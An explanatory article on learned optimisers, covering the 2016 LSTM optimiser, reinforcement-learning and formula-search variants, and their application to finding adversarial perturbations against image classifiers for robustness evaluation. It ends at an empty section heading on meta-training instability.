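# Learned optimisers and their use for generating adversarial perturbations

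## What are learned optimisers and adversarial perturbations?

A learned optimiser is a trained rule for improving a set of numbers step by step. It is usually a small neural network, used in place of the short formula that does this job in ordinary machine learning. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input, such as a photograph, so that a model gets it wrong. Finding a good perturbation is an optimisation problem, and a few research groups tried learned optimisers on it, mostly between 2018 and 2021.

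### Hand-designed update rules

A neural network has parameters, or weights, which together form a long vector $\theta$. A loss function $f(\theta)$ condenses the network's mistakes on some data into a single number, lower being better, and training is the search for a $\theta$ that makes the number small. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ is the vector of partial derivatives: it gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent moves the opposite way:

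$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the step size, or learning rate. For the one-parameter loss $f(\theta)=\theta^2$, the gradient is $2\theta$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$, updates starting from $\theta = 1$ give 0.8, then 0.64, and continue towards the minimum at 0.

Real networks can have millions of parameters, and researchers usually compute each gradient on a small random batch of data, which makes it noisy. Momentum copes with the noise by remembering. Writing $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$, it takes the step

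$$-\alpha\left(g_t + \mu g_{t-1} + \mu^2 g_{t-2} + \dots\right)$$

with a decay factor $\mu$ below 1. If the gradient for some parameter keeps the same value, the terms add up, and with $\mu = 0.9$ the step grows to as much as ten times its original size. If the gradient keeps flipping sign, the terms largely cancel.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

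$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small early on, so Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ to get corrected values $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The update is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + 10^{-8}}$$

where the tiny constant prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The division makes the rule indifferent to scale: multiply every gradient by 100 and the steps barely change. It also keeps each step to roughly $\alpha$ or less, and shrinks the step when recent gradients disagree about the direction. On the very first step the ratio is almost exactly $g_1/|g_1|$, so Adam moves each parameter by $\alpha$ according to the sign of its gradient and nothing else.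 (The standard adversarial attack, described below, makes the same move at every step.)

More than a decade after Adam was published, the *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts it among the most commonly used optimisers of its kind in deep learning. Its theoretical support is limited, though. Kingma and Ba analysed convergence for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and the evidence for using Adam on them was its good performance in experiments.

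### From a formula to a trainable function

*Learning to Optimize* (Li and Malik, 2016) describes every iterative optimiser as a function $\pi$ that takes the history of the run and returns the next step. For gradient descent, $\pi$ multiplies the latest gradient by $-\alpha$. For momentum, it takes a weighted sum of all the gradients so far. Adam also fits this description, because $v_t$ can be computed from the history as a weighted sum of the squared gradients.

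Once the rule is a function from past gradients to an update, nothing obliges anyone to write that function by hand. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced it with a neural network that has parameters $\phi$ of its own. In the notation used here the update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u_\phi(g_1, \dots, g_t)$$

The optimiser improves the vector $\theta$, called the optimisee, and has its own parameters $\phi$. Each example problem is called a task, and meta-training adjusts $\phi$ over many tasks until the updates work well.

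Andrychowicz and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorems of Wolpert and Macready to explain why a trained function might beat Adam. The theorems show that in combinatorial optimisation no algorithm does better than a random strategy in expectation, so an optimiser can gain an advantage only by specialising in some class of problems. Researchers have always done this by analysing a class mathematically and designing a rule to suit it, but meta-training lets them specify the class with examples. This is a reasonable argument for trying meta-training, but the theorems don't guarantee that it will find whatever structure the examples share, and a rule that owes its advantage to one class of tasks may do badly on another.

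### Learning the rule and learning the starting point

The literature on learned attacks also borrows from a neighbouring method with a confusingly similar purpose. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed what everyone now calls MAML. It too trains over many tasks, but the update rule stays ordinary gradient descent and the thing it learns is the point from which descent starts. For task $i$ with loss $f_i$, one step from the shared start $\theta$ gives

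$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla f_i(\theta)$$

and MAML chooses $\theta$ to minimise the sum of $f_i(\theta_i')$ over the tasks. The loss it minimises is the loss after the step, so its training has to differentiate through the step, taking a gradient of a gradient.

A toy example shows the difference. Suppose each task is to minimise $(\theta - c)^2$, with $c = -1$ in one task and $c = 3$ in the other. With a fixed step size of 0.1, MAML would learn a starting point of 1, midway between the two solutions, and one step from there would leave a loss of 2.56 on either task. An optimiser that can learn its step size would find 0.5, which reaches $c$ in one step from any starting point, even for values of $c$ not seen in meta-training. The example favours the learned rule because real tasks rarely share such a simple structure. When good solutions lie close together, learning a good starting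 point may help more than learning a better step.

Learning a starting point and learning an optimiser combine easily. Finn and colleagues note that MAML's step size can be meta-learned, and they cite earlier work in which Ravi and Larochelle learned both a starting point and an optimiser.

### Before 2016

The idea of learning a learning rule predates modern deep learning. In *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, first circulated as a Montreal technical report in 1990, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1991) treated the rule that changes a connection between neurons as a function with adjustable parameters, shared by many neurons. They proposed to fit those parameters by gradient descent or by genetic algorithms (which mutate candidates and keep the best). Their aim was a biologically plausible rule rather than a faster one. By 1995, in *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs*, the same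 three researchers were estimating rules on one set of tasks and testing them on another, a test that learned optimisers still have to pass.

Also in 1990, Cotter and Conwell proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that a network whose weights never change can approximate a learning algorithm that works by changing weights. The network has to be recurrent, meaning that some of its outputs feed back in as inputs at the next step. In *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) explained that the weights encode the learning algorithm and the signals fed back through the network store what it has learned so far.

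If the weights encode an algorithm, training the weights improves the algorithm. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) drew that conclusion in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, where they called a recurrent network with random weights "simply a very inefficient learning machine". Earlier attempts to improve such machines had mostly used evolutionary search, which becomes too slow with many weights. Gradient descent can train networks with many more weights.

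Their experiments, which they also describe in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), fed a network a sequence of examples from an unknown function. At each step the network received a new input together with the correct answer to the previous one, and had to predict the current answer. After a while the function changed without warning. Several standard recurrent designs failed even on simple logical functions of two inputs. Only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose memory cells can hold a value over many steps, succeeded. After 25,000 passes through the meta-training data, an LSTM with 5,373 weights could learn to fit a new quadratic function of two variables from about 35 examples, without further changes to its weights.

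Here a single network held both its current model of the function and the procedure for improving that model, and Hochreiter and colleagues point out that the two cannot in general be separated. The network was not yet an optimiser in the present sense, because it did not update the weights of a second network. Andrychowicz and colleagues built on this work in 2016, using an LSTM to update the weights of a separate network. Li and Malik trained an optimiser by reinforcement learning at about the same time.

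Who came first is disputed. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, dates his work on the subject to a 1987 diploma thesis and his gradient-based methods to 1992, nine years before the LSTM experiments. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe his early systems, which could modify their own weights, as perhaps the most general approach, but say this generality made them very difficult to train.

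### Adversarial examples and the standard attack

In training, the data stay fixed and the weights move. An adversarial attack reverses this: the weights stay fixed and the input moves. Let $f$ now stand for a finished classifier, $x$ for an image (a vector of pixel values), $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, define an adversarial example as the solution of

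$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The expression $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.03, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than 0.03. The difference $x'-x$ is the perturbation, which is the optimisee in an attack.

The attacker wants the classifier to choose a wrong label and uses a high loss as a proxy for this, but a higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. A classifier with ten labels that gives the correct one a probability of 0.15 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine is still right, with a loss of about 1.9. If it instead gives the correct label 0.45 and one other label 0.55, it is wrong, with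 a loss of only 0.8. Some attacks therefore use a margin loss, the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct one, which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

The simplest gradient attack takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, and its step is

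$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient here is with respect to the pixels. Taking its sign turns each nonzero partial derivative into $+1$ or $-1$, so all those pixels move by the same amount $\alpha$, each in the direction that should increase the loss, as the attacker wants. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. With $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can reach 0.53 in three steps, and a fourth step upwards leaves it there. Attackers usually start from a random point within the allowed range and may restart several times.

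PGD is a strong baseline, and a learned rule may have little room to improve on it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but nearly all had similar final losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better perturbations than PGD. They also reported that networks trained to withstand PGD withstood a range of other attacks.

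The hundred thousand restarts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all use PGD on the same loss and can't show what a different update rule or loss would find. Yang and colleagues point to later work in which stronger attacks revealed that earlier evaluations had overstated the robustness of some defences. They hoped a learned optimiser would help to close this gap between measured and actual robustness.

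### Access and measurement

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and computing it requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights. An attacker with black-box access can't read the weights or gradients, and must either work from the model's outputs on chosen inputs or compute a perturbation on another model, which may not work on the target. Outputs provide much less information than gradients, and the attacker may also face a query budget, a cap on the number of requests.

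The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on both the model and the attack. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scored more than 89% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) against the strongest white-box attacks they tried. The same networks scored more than 95% and 64%, respectively, against weaker black-box attacks.

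An attack can fail on an image even when another perturbation within $\epsilon$ would succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Stronger attacks can lower this bound, so researchers want them in order to measure robustness more accurately.

### Thousands of similar problems

Measuring robust accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images means solving 10,000 maximisation problems, which share a classifier, a loss and a constraint and differ only in the image and its label. Testing a second defence means solving another 10,000 of much the same form. Learned optimisers are meant for many related tasks like these, where creating a new task only requires picking another image and the computation used for meta-training is spread over all the tasks. Yang and colleagues give this as their reason for the approach, and expect a trained network to exploit structure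 that the problems share across images and defences.

The substitution is also easy. Attack designers had already replaced PGD's plain sign step with momentum and Adam, and a neural network can replace it in the same way without changing the projection. The network still needs a new gradient from the classifier at every step, so 100 steps on 10,000 images require a million gradients, the same as for PGD. To justify the extra computation of meta-training, the network must reach a higher loss than PGD in those 100 steps, or the same loss in fewer.

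## How does a neural network learn an update rule?

Meta-training works like ordinary training, except that it adjusts the parameters of an optimiser instead of those of a model. The optimiser, with parameters $\phi$, runs on a task, the meta-loss measures how well the run went, and gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ to reduce it. The optimiser doesn't have to be a neural network, and the arithmetic is short when $\phi$ is a single number.

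### Learning one step size

Take two tasks with losses of the form $f(\theta) = \tfrac12 a\theta^2$, where $a$ is 1 in one task and 3 in the other. The number $a$ is the curvature, and a larger $a$ makes a steeper bowl. Every run starts at $\theta = 1$ and takes one step of gradient descent, and the only thing to learn is the step size $\phi$. The gradient is $a\theta$, so the step lands on $1 - \phi a$, where the loss is $\tfrac12 a(1-\phi a)^2$. The average over the two tasks is the meta-loss:

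$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \tfrac14(1-\phi)^2 + \tfrac34(1-3\phi)^2$$

Its derivative with respect to $\phi$ is the meta-gradient:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\phi} = -\tfrac12(1-\phi) - \tfrac92(1-3\phi)$$

At $\phi = 0$ the meta-gradient is $-5$. Gradient descent on $\phi$, with its own step size of 0.05, moves $\phi$ to 0.25, then 0.325, then 0.3475, and converges to $10/28 \approx 0.357$, where the meta-gradient is zero.

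The learned step size is a compromise between the ideal values for the two bowls, which are 1 for the shallow one and 1/3 for the steep one. It ends up close to 1/3 because errors increase the loss more in the steep bowl. The step reduces the average loss from 1.0 to about 0.11. The rule also works on a task with $a = 2$, which meta-training did not include, reducing the loss from 1.0 to about 0.08.

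With $a = 10$, however, the loss rises from 5 to about 33. The step multiplies $\theta$ by roughly $-2.6$, so it overshoots the minimum by more than the original distance, and each further step would multiply the loss by 6.6 again. The loss grows for any $a$ above 5.6, though more slowly when $a$ is below 10. Meta-training did not penalise this behaviour because it used only curvatures of 1 and 3.

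### Replacing the step size with an LSTM

Andrychowicz and colleagues put a recurrent network $m$ where the toy example has a step size. With $u_t$ for the update (their paper calls it $g_t$, which here remains the gradient), the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u_t, \qquad (u_t,\, h_{t+1}) = m(g_t,\, h_t,\, \phi)$$

The hidden state $h_t$ is the network's memory of earlier gradients, and $\phi$ now stands for all the network's weights. During a run, $\phi$ stays fixed while $\theta$ and $h$ change.

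The network is an LSTM, and each of its units stores a number $c_t$ and revises it at every step:

$$c_t = k_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde c_t, \qquad \text{output}_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\tilde c_t$ is a candidate value for the unit to store, between $-1$ and 1. The other three quantities, called gates, lie between 0 and 1. The gate $k_t$ sets how much of the old value the unit keeps, $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate it adds, and $o_t$ sets how much of the result it passes on. The unit uses trained weights to compute the candidate and all three gates from the current input and its layer's previous outputs.

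Momentum and Adam's running average of gradients are approximately special cases of the LSTM's cell update. If $k_t$ stays at 0.9, $i_t$ stays at 1, and the candidate is proportional to the gradient, then $c_t$ is the decaying sum of past gradients that momentum uses. Setting $i_t$ to 0.1 instead makes $c_t$ Adam's running average. An LSTM can also vary its gates from step to step in response to the gradients, whereas momentum and Adam have fixed decay factors.

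### One small network for every coordinate

A neural network has many thousands of weights to optimise, and an LSTM that took in all their gradients at once would be enormous. Even a single fully connected layer mapping 10,000 gradients to 10,000 updates would have 100 million weights, and it would work only for problems with exactly 10,000 parameters.

Andrychowicz and colleagues used a coordinate-wise design, applying the same small LSTM (two layers of 20 units, roughly 5,000 weights in all) separately to each coordinate of $\theta$. The LSTM takes in the gradient for one coordinate and returns that coordinate's update. Each coordinate has its own hidden state, so two parameters with different gradient histories can receive quite different updates from the same weights.

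Applying the same network to each parameter separately makes the update rule independent of the number and order of the parameters. A larger optimisee needs more hidden states but no new weights, so an optimiser meta-trained on small problems can at least run on large ones. Adam's rule has the same independence because it also applies one formula to each parameter.

The design uses a good deal of memory. Each of the 40 LSTM units keeps two numbers between steps, its stored value and its output, so the optimiser stores 80 numbers for every parameter it optimises, compared with two for Adam.

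An update rule that receives one coordinate at a time can't use information about the others. For example, it can't compute the total length of the gradient, so it can't apply the common safeguard of shrinking the whole gradient when that length exceeds a threshold. In an appendix, Andrychowicz and colleagues describe variants that let coordinates communicate. One averages the outputs of certain units over all coordinates after each step, which is enough to implement this safeguard. Another adds a shared memory through which the optimiser could, in theory, imitate BFGS, a classical method that estimates how the slope along one parameter depends on the others.

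Gradients can also differ in size by several orders of magnitude, especially between layers of a network, and neural networks handle such inputs badly because they tend to ignore small variations next to large ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore converted each gradient $g$ into a pair of numbers:

$$g \;\to\; \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{\log|g|}{p},\ \mathrm{sign}(g)\right) & \text{if } |g| \ge e^{-p} \\[2mm] \left(-1,\ e^{p} g\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

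With $p = 10$, the value they used, a gradient of 0.01 becomes $(-0.46, 1)$ and a gradient of $-100$ becomes $(0.46, -1)$. The LSTM thus gets size and direction as separate inputs of moderate magnitude. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as $g$ approaches zero, so gradients smaller than about 0.000045 in magnitude use the other branch, which turns 0.00001 into $(-1, 0.22)$. The two branches agree at the boundary. They report that multiplying all gradients by a suitable constant also worked, but that the logarithmic version was more robust and slightly better on some problems.

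### The meta-loss and truncated unrolling

The toy example judged a run by its final loss. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a weighted sum of the losses along the whole run:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, w_1 f(\theta_1) + w_2 f(\theta_2) + \dots + w_T f(\theta_T)\,\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks, $T$ is the length of the run, and the designer chooses the weights $w_t$. Putting all the weight on the last step gives the final loss again. They set every $w_t$ to 1.

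They gave the loss at every step a weight of 1 because of how they computed the meta-gradient. They unrolled the run, treating its successive updates as one long computation, and used backpropagation, the usual method for finding gradients in neural networks, to trace how each weight of the LSTM had affected the losses. Unrolling a long run takes a lot of memory, and its meta-gradients can explode, a problem the next section discusses. So they truncated the computation, in most experiments splitting runs of 100 steps into stretches of 20. If only the final loss counted, the first four stretches would contain no loss and the optimiser would learn nothing from them, whereas weighting every step lets it learn from all five.

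The weights given to the losses at each step affect what the optimiser learns. Losses are largest at the start of a run, so a sum over the run favours an optimiser that makes quick early progress, even if it ends up slightly worse. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, observed this on linear regression. The learned optimiser had a lower average loss than momentum only because of its lower losses in the early steps, and momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run. An attacker who needs one successful perturbation at the end of the run may prefer different weights.

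Andrychowicz and colleagues took one more shortcut, which the toy example can illustrate if it takes two steps. After the second step, $\theta_2 = \theta_1 - \phi a\theta_1$, and the derivative with respect to the step size is

$$\frac{d\theta_2}{d\phi} = -a\theta_0 - a\theta_1 - \phi\, a\, \frac{d\theta_1}{d\phi}$$

The last term appears because $\phi$ determined where the first step landed, and so influenced the gradient there. It contains the second derivative of the loss, which in this example is $a$. For a neural network, second derivatives take a lot of computation, and Andrychowicz and colleagues dropped all such terms, in effect assuming that the gradients fed to the optimiser do not depend on $\phi$.

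With $\phi = 0.357$ and $a = 1$, the shortcut gives a derivative of $-1.64$ where the true value is $-1.29$, which is tolerable. With $a = 3$, it gives $-2.79$ where the true value is $+0.43$. Because the sign is wrong, the final loss on that task would push meta-training to lengthen a step that is already slightly too long. The error is large because each step in the steep bowl changes the gradient almost completely. When $\phi a$ is small, a step barely changes the gradient, so the missing term is also small.

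### The 2016 experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained their LSTMs with Adam, choosing Adam's learning rate by random search. At regular intervals they froze the optimiser and tested it, and they kept the version with the best validation loss. They then compared it on freshly sampled problems with four baselines: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam, RMSprop (which rescales gradients much as Adam does, but without averaging them) and Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a variant of momentum. They tuned each baseline's learning rate for each problem and left its other settings at their defaults. The results were reported as loss curves, not tables.

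The simplest tasks were to minimise quadratic functions of ten variables, $f(\theta) = \|W\theta - y\|_2^2$, with random entries in the matrix $W$ and the vector $y$. On new functions from the same distribution, the learned optimiser's average loss fell well below every baseline's over 100 steps.

They then meta-trained an optimiser to train a small network, with one hidden layer of 20 units, on MNIST using 128 images per step. The tasks differed only in the network's initial weights and the random choice of images. The LSTM clearly outperformed Adam, RMSprop and Nesterov's method, which performed about equally. It stayed ahead over 200 steps, twice the length used in meta-training, but its results on altered architectures were mixed, as a later section describes. A run of 100 steps uses 12,800 images, about a fifth of the MNIST training set, so the comparison covers only the start of training.

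For CIFAR-10, Andrychowicz and colleagues used a network with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, and one fully connected layer. The two kinds of layer differed too much for a single LSTM to handle all coordinates, so they gave each kind its own LSTM. The resulting optimiser reduced the loss much faster than the baselines, including on subsets containing only two or five of the ten categories. Another optimiser, meta-trained only on the remaining categories, did nearly as well on these subsets.

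The image-styling experiment comes closest to an adversarial attack, because its optimisee is an image and the network involved stays fixed. The task is to find an image that has the content of one picture and the style of another:

$$f(\theta) = \alpha\, C(\theta, c) + \beta\, S(\theta, s) + \gamma\, R(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of pixel values, $c$ is the content picture and $s$ is the style picture. The first two terms compare the images using a trained convolutional network, and the third encourages smoothness. Each content picture creates a new task, as each photograph does in an attack.

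Andrychowicz and colleagues used 1,800 content pictures, a single style and images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 coordinates each. Each run had 128 steps, unrolled 32 at a time. On test pictures with the same style and resolution, the learned optimiser beat all the standard ones. Its coordinate-wise design also let it run on images of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 coordinates, where it still performed very well with a new style.

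These results are good evidence that an LSTM can learn to minimise losses over image pixels quickly when the tasks resemble each other. They are weaker evidence of how much better a learned rule is than a carefully tuned ordinary one, because the comparisons used default settings and short runs. Styling an image also puts no limit on how far a pixel may move, whereas in an attack the projection cancels any update that goes beyond $\epsilon$.

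### What the trained networks compute

Andrychowicz and colleagues examined the styling optimiser by tracking single colour values of single pixels through a run. Its updates were larger than those SGD or Adam would have made at the same points. They showed some kind of momentum but were noisier than Adam's, which suggests a shorter memory. When plotted against the current gradient, the update often looked like a step function, with one nearly constant value for negative gradients and another for positive ones. Such an update depends mainly on the gradient's sign, as PGD's does. Occasionally the step went in the opposite direction from Adam's, which Andrychowicz and colleagues did not explain.

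In 2020, Maheswaranathan and colleagues meta-trained a separate recurrent optimiser on each of four problems: linear regression, a standard test function with a curved valley, a small network on a toy dataset, and a convolutional network on MNIST. They compared these optimisers with momentum, RMSprop and Adam, whose settings they picked for each problem from 2,500 random combinations. This was a much tougher comparison than the 2016 one, but the learned optimisers still had the lowest average loss over the run on all four problems.

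To see why, they looked at where the hidden state settles when the gradient is zero. Near such a point the network behaves almost linearly, and its state splits into separate components $v_j$, each of which follows

$$v_j^{k+1} = \beta_j\, v_j^{k} + \alpha_j\, g + \text{const.}$$

This is momentum, with a decay factor $\beta_j$ and a learning rate $\alpha_j$ for each component. In the optimiser for the curved valley, one component dominated, so much of the network's behaviour near this point was ordinary momentum. Some other learned optimisers had a decay factor that exactly matched the best hand-tuned value, and performed no better than tuned momentum.

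The networks had also learned a soft form of gradient clipping, in which updates grow in proportion to the gradient up to a point and then level off. They used it more in tasks where large gradients were common. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found learning-rate schedules and ways of adapting the learning rate during a run, some of them new. Much of the advantage of these learned optimisers came from familiar techniques adjusted to the task, so PGD with momentum and a tuned step-size schedule is a fairer baseline for a learned attack rule than plain PGD.

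### Meta-training by reinforcement learning

Li and Malik used reinforcement learning to train an optimiser without differentiating through the optimisation run. In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses an action in each state of a process and is trained to keep the total cost low. Li and Malik treated the optimisation run as the process and the update rule as the policy. The state consists of the current point and the recent losses and gradients, the action is the next step, and the cost is the loss at the current point. The total cost is therefore the sum of the losses along the run, which is the meta-loss used by Andrychowicz and colleagues with all weights equal to 1.

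The policy was trained with guided policy search, a method from robotics. It runs the current optimiser on the tasks and fits simple local models of how the losses and gradients respond to each step. It uses these models to calculate somewhat better sequences of steps, trains the network to imitate them by supervised learning, and then repeats the cycle. In the first round, the network imitated gradient descent with momentum, tuned separately for each task, so it started from a rule that already worked.

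The network was small, with one hidden layer of 50 units, and its inputs covered the previous 25 steps. Li and Malik did not include the current point in the inputs, because a rule given this point could memorise where the solutions of the training tasks lie. In the conference version of the paper, they say they wanted a rule that suits a type of model whatever the data, unlike the 2016 LSTM, which they regard as specialised to a task or a family of tasks. A specialised rule might be enough for someone attacking a single classifier.

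Li and Malik tested their learned optimiser on tiny problems. On logistic regression with four parameters, a convex problem, it beat gradient descent, momentum and conjugate gradient at almost every step. L-BFGS, a lower-memory version of BFGS, reached slightly better final losses than the learned optimiser. The averages exclude the 6% of test problems on which L-BFGS or conjugate gradient diverged or oscillated. On a non-convex form of regression, momentum was faster for about 30 steps before the learned optimiser overtook it. The learned optimiser had its largest lead on a neural network with 12 parameters, and Li and Malik suggest that hand-designed rules leave more room for improvement on harder problems.

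The method could not scale up directly because its running time grows with the cube of the number of state dimensions. Li and Malik (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets*, solved this much as Andrychowicz and colleagues had, by making all entries in a weight matrix share an update rule. They then meta-trained an LSTM on a single task, training a network of about 2,800 parameters on a compressed version of MNIST, and used it to train networks on face images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The LSTM reduced the loss faster than seven hand-designed optimisers on all three datasets.

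In the same study, Li and Malik ran a rare independent test of the 2016 method by Andrychowicz and colleagues, using it to meta-train an optimiser on the same MNIST task. The optimiser did well on the CIFAR datasets but failed to reach the optimum on the faces dataset, and it diverged in several harder settings with smaller batches or larger networks.

Li and Malik's optimiser may have transferred better than the 2016 design because of its inputs alone, rather than because of reinforcement learning. The 2016 design takes in only gradients. Li and Malik divided each gradient by the size of an earlier one, and also gave their optimiser the relative change in the loss and the relative length of recent steps. These inputs vary less from problem to problem. A single training task was also a poor fit for a method designed to learn from a distribution of tasks.

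### Optimisers that receive only function values

An attacker with black-box access has no gradients to feed into any of these rules. Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent*, meta-trained an optimiser for this situation, though they did not apply it to attacks. At each step a recurrent network takes in the last point it tried, $x_{t-1}$, and the function value found there, $y_{t-1}$, and proposes the next point:

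$$(h_t,\, x_t) = \mathrm{RNN}_\phi(h_{t-1},\, x_{t-1},\, y_{t-1})$$

Meta-training still used gradients to trace how the network's weights had affected the function values it found, so the training functions had to be differentiable. Chen and colleagues generated these functions from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. Once trained, the optimiser needs only function values, not gradients.

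Searching without gradients means deciding when to explore new regions and when to refine the best point so far, and the meta-loss strongly affected this balance. An optimiser trained on the plain sum of function values explored too little and often missed the global minimum in a one-dimensional example. Chen and colleagues got better results by rewarding improvement on the best value so far:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OI}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\left\{ f(x_t) - \min_{i<t} f(x_i),\; 0 \right\}\right]$$

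A query that finds a new lowest value reduces this meta-loss by the size of the improvement. Other queries leave it unchanged, so the network is not penalised for exploring.

The trained networks were compared with Spearmint, TPE and SMAC, three software packages for Bayesian optimisation. These packages build a statistical model of the function from the values seen so far and use it to select the next query. Over 100 queries, Spearmint did slightly better on standard test functions with few dimensions, but the learned optimisers improved faster as the number of dimensions rose to six. The two approaches were about equal at choosing training settings for machine learning models.

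The learned optimisers ran far faster. On a six-dimensional test function, Spearmint spent 2,768 seconds choosing its 100 queries, TPE and SMAC about 21 seconds each, and a learned LSTM optimiser 0.02 seconds. These times exclude evaluating the function itself, so the saving matters little when evaluation takes most of the time. In one of the tuning problems, each evaluation required training a network for at least 16 hours on a GPU.

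Two limits make this design hard to use for attacking images. The network takes in the whole point at once, so each number of dimensions requires a newly trained optimiser, and Chen and colleagues found training for long runs difficult. Their problems had a handful of dimensions and 100 queries, whereas a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values.

### Searching for a formula

A learned rule need not be a neural network. Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a network to write formulas and then discarded the network. In their small language for update rules, a formula picks two quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$, applies a simple function to each, and combines the results:

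$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\; b\left(u_1(q_1),\, u_2(q_2)\right)$$

The quantities in a formula include the gradient $g$, its sign, its running average $m$ and the running average of its square. Adam is one such formula. It leaves the corrected average $\hat m$ unchanged and divides it by the square root of the corrected average $\hat v$. A formula can also feed its result into another round of operations, up to four rounds in all. The search spaces contained between a million and a hundred billion candidates.

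A recurrent network proposed the formulas. Bello and colleagues scored each formula by briefly trying seven learning rates, then using the best one to train a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for five passes through the data. The score was that network's accuracy on held-out images. Reinforcement learning then made the recurrent network more likely to propose high-scoring formulas. This approach does not differentiate through the training run, so it avoids truncation and second derivatives. A search usually finished within a day on about 100 ordinary processors.

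Many of the successful formulas contained the product $\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(m)$, which is $+1$ when the current gradient agrees in direction with its recent average and $-1$ when it does not. Bello and colleagues picked out two rules built on it:

$$\text{PowerSign: } e^{\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)}\, g \qquad\qquad \text{AddSign: } \left(1 + \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\right) g$$

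PowerSign multiplies the gradient by about 2.7 when the gradient and its running average have the same sign, and by about 0.37 when their signs differ. AddSign doubles the gradient when the signs match and otherwise leaves the parameter unchanged. Both store one running average per parameter, half of what Adam stores and a small fraction of what the 2016 LSTM stores.

The rules found by search improved modestly on standard rules. On a large CIFAR-10 network, the best variant of AddSign reached a final accuracy of 94.3%, compared with 92.3% for SGD and Adam. That variant had a decay schedule built into its formula, while the standard rules ran at a constant learning rate. When every rule used a decaying learning rate, the best rule found by search scored 95.4% and SGD scored 95.3%. Bello and colleagues had also used this network to choose among dozens of candidate formulas, so these results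 are not an independent test.

The tests on other problems are more informative. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, PowerSign reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for RMSprop. It also raised an English-to-German translation system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 24.5 to 25.0, even though the system's settings had been tuned for Adam. Adam remained better on a language-modelling task, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 63.3, compared with 64.8 for PowerSign and 65.2 for AddSign. Bello and colleagues note that they had chosen the ranges of settings for that task by experimenting with Adam, which may have put their rules at a disadvantage.

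## Why is meta-training unstable, and what helps?

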